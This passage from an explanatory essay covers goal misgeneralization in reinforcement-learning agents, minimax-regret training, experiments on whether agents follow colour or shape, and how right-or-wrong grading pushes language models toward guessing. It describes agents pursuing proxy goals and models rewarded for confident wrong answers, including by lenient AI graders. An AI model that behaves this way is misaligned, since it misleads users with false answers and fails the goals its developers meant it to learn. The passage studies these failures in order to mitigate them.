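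Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal account of this ambiguity. They compare the true goal with a proxy, such as the coin with the end of the level. A level ℓ fails to distinguish them if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

argmax_π V_proxy(π; ℓ) ⊆ argmax_π V_true(π; ℓ)

Here V is the average total reward that a policy earns in that level. Training on such levels can never penalize a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

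A few levels that separate the coin from the end may not be enough to prevent the failure. Suppose that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that 1 percent of levels separate the two. A policy that does as well as possible on the other 99 percent but earns nothing on that 1 percent has an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops once a policy is that close to the best, it could stop at this policy. This shows only that the failure is possible. In Langosco's experiments, separating the coin from the end in 2 percent of levels was enough to prevent most failures.

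Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against a program that searches for the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that ignores the coin, those are levels with the coin in the wrong place. They prove that an agent trained this way to near perfection can't misgeneralise within the available levels, assuming these include levels that expose the failure and the reward is reliable in them. They also find that existing methods of this kind help but sometimes fail. Where the training works, the coin feature also develops under rewards that are explained by the coin rather than the wall.

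When the reward doesn't separate two properties, which one an agent follows depends on its network and earlier training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. But in these tests, shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one goal and then another often still favoured properties of the first.

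These preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each of the 108 agents that had trained without distracting objects. In about 90 percent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. They also built a ten-variable model that applies the policy gradient to a simplified agent, and it predicted the real agents' preferences well. Such a model can help an investigator predict which property an agent will follow, but it can't establish which of the two a feature should have followed, because the reward was the same for both.

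### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models provide an example of a wrong reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such answers persist partly because of how people grade language models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores less than declining to answer and sometimes scores more.

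If developers use the same grading as a reward, the policy gradient favours guessing. Suppose a model guesses on half of a set of hard questions and declines the rest, and that 20 percent of its guesses are right. A right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.1. Relative to that average, a right guess has an advantage of 0.9 and a wrong guess has an advantage of −0.1. The average advantage of guessing is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10, and the advantage of declining is −0.10. Training will therefore make the model guess more, even though four in five of its guesses are wrong.

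Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. In the example, guessing would earn −7 on average, so training would teach the model to decline to answer.

Suppose the model contains one feature that supplies a date and another that makes it give a date instead of declining to answer. When the model gives the wrong birthday, the date feature is false if its content is *this person was born on 7 March*. The other feature may be correct. If right-or-wrong grading strengthened it because guessing earned more reward than declining, its most plausible content is something like *an answer will score better here than declining*, which is true. Like the known-entity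 features, it would be false if its content were *I know the answer*, but training that rewards guessing gives little reason to assign it that content.

Training under this grading reinforces the habit of guessing, though a wrong guess gets no reward. But some tests use another language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Training on such grades would reward the false answer directly. If the grader consistently accepted a certain kind of false answer, features that helped produce it would be doing what training selected them for. The answer would still be false, and the developers would have to correct the grader before further training could correct the model.
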